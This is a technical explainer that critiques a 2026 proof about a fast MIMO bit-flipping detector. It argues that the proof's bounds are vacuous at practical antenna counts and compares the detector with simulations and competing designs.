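The proof doesn't make the detector perform any better. Engineers have simulated almost the same detector since 2008 and could have built it at any time. To help them now, the theorem would have to give failure rates for real array sizes and apply to realistic channels, and it does neither. Press reports in August still presented the proof as a practical advance. Sakthivel called it a "breakthrough" that was "opening new possibilities for wireless technology", and the University of Wisconsin-Madison's clip linked it to modern mobile networks.

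### The bounds at practical sizes

The first half of the proof shows that rounding leaves too many wrong bits with probability at most 2/(log N)^(1/4). For N = 64 antennas, this bound is 1.4, which is uninformative because every probability is at most 1. The bound falls below 1 only when N exceeds about 8.9 million.

The second half of the proof rules out traps among vectors with up to 4N/(log N)^(1/4) wrong bits. For 64 antennas, that limit is 179 bits, but a vector has only 64. For any N with fewer than 112 digits, the range includes every possible vector, so the proof would have to show that there are no traps anywhere.

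The table shows how large N has to be for each step of the proof, using the constants that Papailiopoulos chose.

| Requirement | log N must exceed | Digits in N |
|---|---|---|
| Failure bound for rounding is below 1 | 16 | 7 |
| Controlled range is smaller than the whole space | 256 | 112 |
| Noise bound works for many wrong bits | 4,160 | about 1,800 |
| Noise bound works for few wrong bits | 28,400 | about 12,300 |
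| Column-length bound works for few wrong bits | 77,400 | about 33,600 |
| Failure bound for rounding is below 10% | 160,000 | about 69,500 |
| Column-length bound works for many wrong bits | 2.7 × 10^14 | over 100 trillion |

The detector may do better than the proof guarantees. For 64 antennas at ρ = 2 log N, the proof allows 45 wrong bits after rounding, but the Marchenko–Pastur estimate is about four. If that estimate is right, the search would usually need only a few flips.

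Useful guarantees at practical sizes are possible, at least for ML detection. For 64 antennas at ρ = 20 (13 dB), the union bound of Hansen and colleagues is about 1.1%, so ML detection by exhaustive search fails at most that often. Nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for the fast detector.

The threshold is also a poor operating point for a small array. With 64 antennas, the threshold ρ = 2 log N is 9.2 dB, and even ML detection would get more than one message in ten wrong there.

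### What simulations show

Papailiopoulos reports no simulations, and as of early December 2026 nobody else appears to have published any for his exact detector. The closest simulations are by Mohammed and colleagues, whose detector also starts from the LMMSE estimate and flips the best bit at each step.

ML detection would have taken too long to simulate, so they compared their search's error rate with a lower bound, the error rate of a single-antenna link with the same SNR and no fading. This bound is Q(√ρ), which is also the error rate of a receiver that already knows every bit but one. No detector can beat it, so if the search comes close, ML detection can't do much better.

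With two bits per antenna, the lower bound reaches a bit error rate of one in 1,000 at 9.8 dB. As the arrays grew, the SNR that the search needed for the same error rate approached 9.8 dB, and it was close for messages of hundreds of bits. For 200 bits, 2 log N is 10.3 dB, so these simulations cover roughly the SNRs that the theorem is about. However, they measure the bit error rate, and at one in 1,000, about 18% of 200-bit messages would still contain an error if errors were independent.

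The search did worse in small systems. Below about ten antennas, adding antennas at both ends made its performance worse, and Mohammed and colleagues had no theoretical explanation. Sun writes that ML detection is generally much better than a search over small neighbourhoods in small and medium systems, although the two can perform equally well in large ones. Part of the reason is probably that short columns are often far from perpendicular. Two random columns with 16 entries typically have an inner product about 25% as large as their squared length, compared with 7% for columns with 200 entries.

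Traps can matter even with 60 antennas. The search of Vardhan and colleagues, which started from a matched filter, got about nine bits in a million wrong at 20 dB. The union bound puts ML detection's bit error rate there below one in 10^20, so almost all the errors came from the search getting stuck. A better starting point might have avoided many of them. Still, a fast detector's error rate can be excellent by ordinary standards and many orders of magnitude above that of ML detection.

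### Spare antennas and correlated channels

The theorem assumes equal numbers of bits and measurements. Real base stations often have antennas to spare, and detection becomes progressively easier as the number of receiving antennas rises (Grimaldi, Duffee and colleagues, 2026, *Physics-Inspired Probabilistic Computing for Extremely Large-Scale MIMO Detection*). But square systems do exist. *Near-Optimal Low-Complexity MIMO Detection via Structured Reduced-Search Enumeration* (Vijayan, 2026) describes base stations with four antennas that have to serve four users at once to carry enough traffic.

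The proof would probably extend to any fixed ratio of measurements to bits above 1, since its bounds become easier to satisfy. As written, it would not extend to ratios below 1. With only 0.9N measurements, the LMMSE estimate is zero in a tenth of all directions, so its average squared error is at least N/10 at any SNR. The first half of the proof works only if that error becomes negligible compared with N. Papailiopoulos doesn't state a theorem for either case.

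The assumption of independent Gaussian channel entries is more serious. The result would probably still hold for independent entries that aren't Gaussian, at least for random messages, because the trace estimate already covers many such channels and the column lengths should behave similarly. But real antennas are often close together, which makes their channels correlated.

Correlation can change the threshold. Suppose the columns of two neighbouring antennas have a correlation of 0.75 and their transmitted bits differ. Reversing both bits then moves the noiseless received signal only half as far, in squared distance, as reversing one. If there are many such pairs, even ML detection needs an SNR of at least about 4 log N. Bit flipping has an additional problem, because once both bits are wrong, correcting either one alone typically increases the squared error. No theorem covers this case,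 but Mohammed and colleagues cite simulations in which a similar search came close to capacity on a correlated channel with 16 antennas at each end, using an error-correcting code and an estimated channel matrix.

### Estimating the channel

Real receivers have only an estimate of H, and the noise in the pilot symbols makes it inexact.

For the Gaussian model, a short calculation extends the theorem to this case. Suppose the transmitter first sends N mutually orthogonal pilot vectors at the same power as the data, and the receiver uses them to compute the minimum-mean-square-error estimate of H. Each entry of the estimate then has an error of variance 1/(1 + ρ), independent of the estimate.

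For any fixed message, these errors act as extra Gaussian noise of variance ρ/(1 + ρ) in each measurement. The receiver therefore faces the original detection problem again, with the estimated matrix in place of H and an effective SNR of

ρ²/(1 + 2ρ).

For large ρ, the effective SNR is about ρ/2. The theorem applies as long as the effective SNR is at least 2 log N, so estimating the channel this way raises the required ρ by about 3 dB. With 64 antennas, it rises from 8.3 to 17.1. Longer pilots reduce this increase but leave less time for data.

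This calculation assumes that the channel stays the same between the pilots and the data. If users move, the channel estimate goes out of date. Vijayan notes that linear receivers are highly sensitive to this when there are no spare antennas.

### More bits per symbol

The theorem covers symbols with two possible values, +1 and −1. Phone networks commonly use quadrature amplitude modulation (QAM), in which the real and imaginary parts of each complex symbol can each take several values. In 256-QAM, each part has 16 possible values.

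At the same average power, using more levels puts them closer together. With L levels, counting errors to the next level gives a first-order threshold (L² − 1)/3 times the one for two levels. For 16 levels the factor is 85, or 19.3 dB, so the threshold for ML detection would be about 170 log N.

Mohammed and colleagues conjectured that their convergence result extends to larger QAM symbols, because their simulations with 16-QAM showed a similar trend. Nobody appears to have extended the 2026 theorem to these symbols. The theorem doesn't strictly cover even 4-QAM, which amounts to two ordinary bits, because turning a complex channel into a real one repeats each entry of H.

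### Error-correcting codes and arithmetic

Papailiopoulos's detector returns only a list of bits. A decoder for an error-correcting code works better if the detector also reports how reliable each bit is. A common measure is the increase in cost from the best candidate to the best candidate with the opposite value for that bit.

Bit flipping could supply a rough version of this, since by the time it stops it has computed the cost of flipping each bit. But the result can be badly overconfident. In the two-bit example, the detector stops at (1, −1). Flipping the first bit alone would raise the cost by 4.80, but flipping both bits, which gives (−1, 1), would raise it by only 0.52.

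A theorem for coded systems would have to describe how useful the detector's confidence values are to the decoder, because exact recovery is not the detector's goal in such systems.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding errors. This is its least worrying assumption, because the detector's linear system is well conditioned at ordinary sizes.

### What detector designers were working on in 2026

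Grimaldi and colleagues describe the MMSE detector, the linear method used as the starting point here, as the industry standard. TU Berlin's *Chapter Summary* says that linear detectors require little computation and are easy to run in parallel, but are always suboptimal. Another option is successive interference cancellation, in which the receiver detects one stream, subtracts its contribution and moves on to the next. Starting with the most reliable stream limits the damage from early mistakes.

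For small arrays, Vijayan's reduced-search detector comes very close to ML detection. Like a sphere decoder, it first makes the channel matrix triangular. It then tries every value of one symbol and, for each value, fills in the remaining symbols one at a time by rounding. It repeats this with each symbol in the starting position and keeps the best result. For four symbols with 64 values each, it checks 256 candidates instead of 16.8 million.

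In Vijayan's simulations on uncoded random channels, the detector showed no noticeable loss compared with ML detection for up to four antennas at each end. With six or eight, it lost no more than about 0.2 dB. The idea dates back to at least 2007, when he applied for a patent on it while working at the chip company Redpine Signals.

The design aims to run in a fixed time and give the decoder confidence values. A fixed running time matters in hardware because a receiver has to finish before the next data arrive. Vijayan's candidate list always contains both values of every bit, so every bit gets a confidence value. As in the two-bit example, these confidence values can be too high because the short list may miss a close competitor. He therefore reduces the confidence when the best competitor ranks low on the list.

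Grimaldi and colleagues are interested in much larger arrays. They say 5G arrays have 64 to 128 antennas and expect 6G systems to have 256 or more. Their detector uses probabilistic bits, which take the value +1 or −1 at random, with odds that depend on the quantity being minimized. It is essentially the Monte Carlo detector Hassibi and colleagues studied, except that it gradually lowers the temperature. It runs 64 copies in parallel, each for 100 passes through all the bits.

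With 32 antennas at each end and one bit per antenna, this detector matched the error rate of the sphere decoder. In larger tests with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 antennas, it made no errors in 8.6 million bits at SNRs above 10 dB, which is 4,200 whole messages for the largest array.

The channel in these tests was probably complex-valued, with two real measurements per bit, which makes detection easier than in Papailiopoulos's model. In the square real model at 12 dB, even a receiver that detected each bit knowing all the other bits would make about 300 errors in 8.6 million bits.

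This approach had more trouble with larger QAM constellations. When several binary variables represent one symbol, the search may have to pass through unlikely combinations to reach a better one, and its error rate stops improving as the signal gets stronger. Grimaldi and colleagues reduced this problem by letting each variable hold a whole symbol, so the search can move directly between any two values. For 256-QAM with 256 antennas at each end, their method took up to 10,000 iterations to outperform MMSE.

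They want detectors that are fast, energy-efficient and suited to special-purpose hardware. These goals don't require a proof.

For binary symbols, their main benchmarks are plain MMSE and, at 32 antennas, the sphere decoder. MMSE followed by bit flipping would be a tougher test. A receiver that already computes the MMSE estimate has done most of the computation, but the flips are harder to run in parallel because each depends on the one before. Engineers would need to measure the error rate and delay on realistic channels, with an error-correcting code, to find out whether adding the flips is worthwhile.
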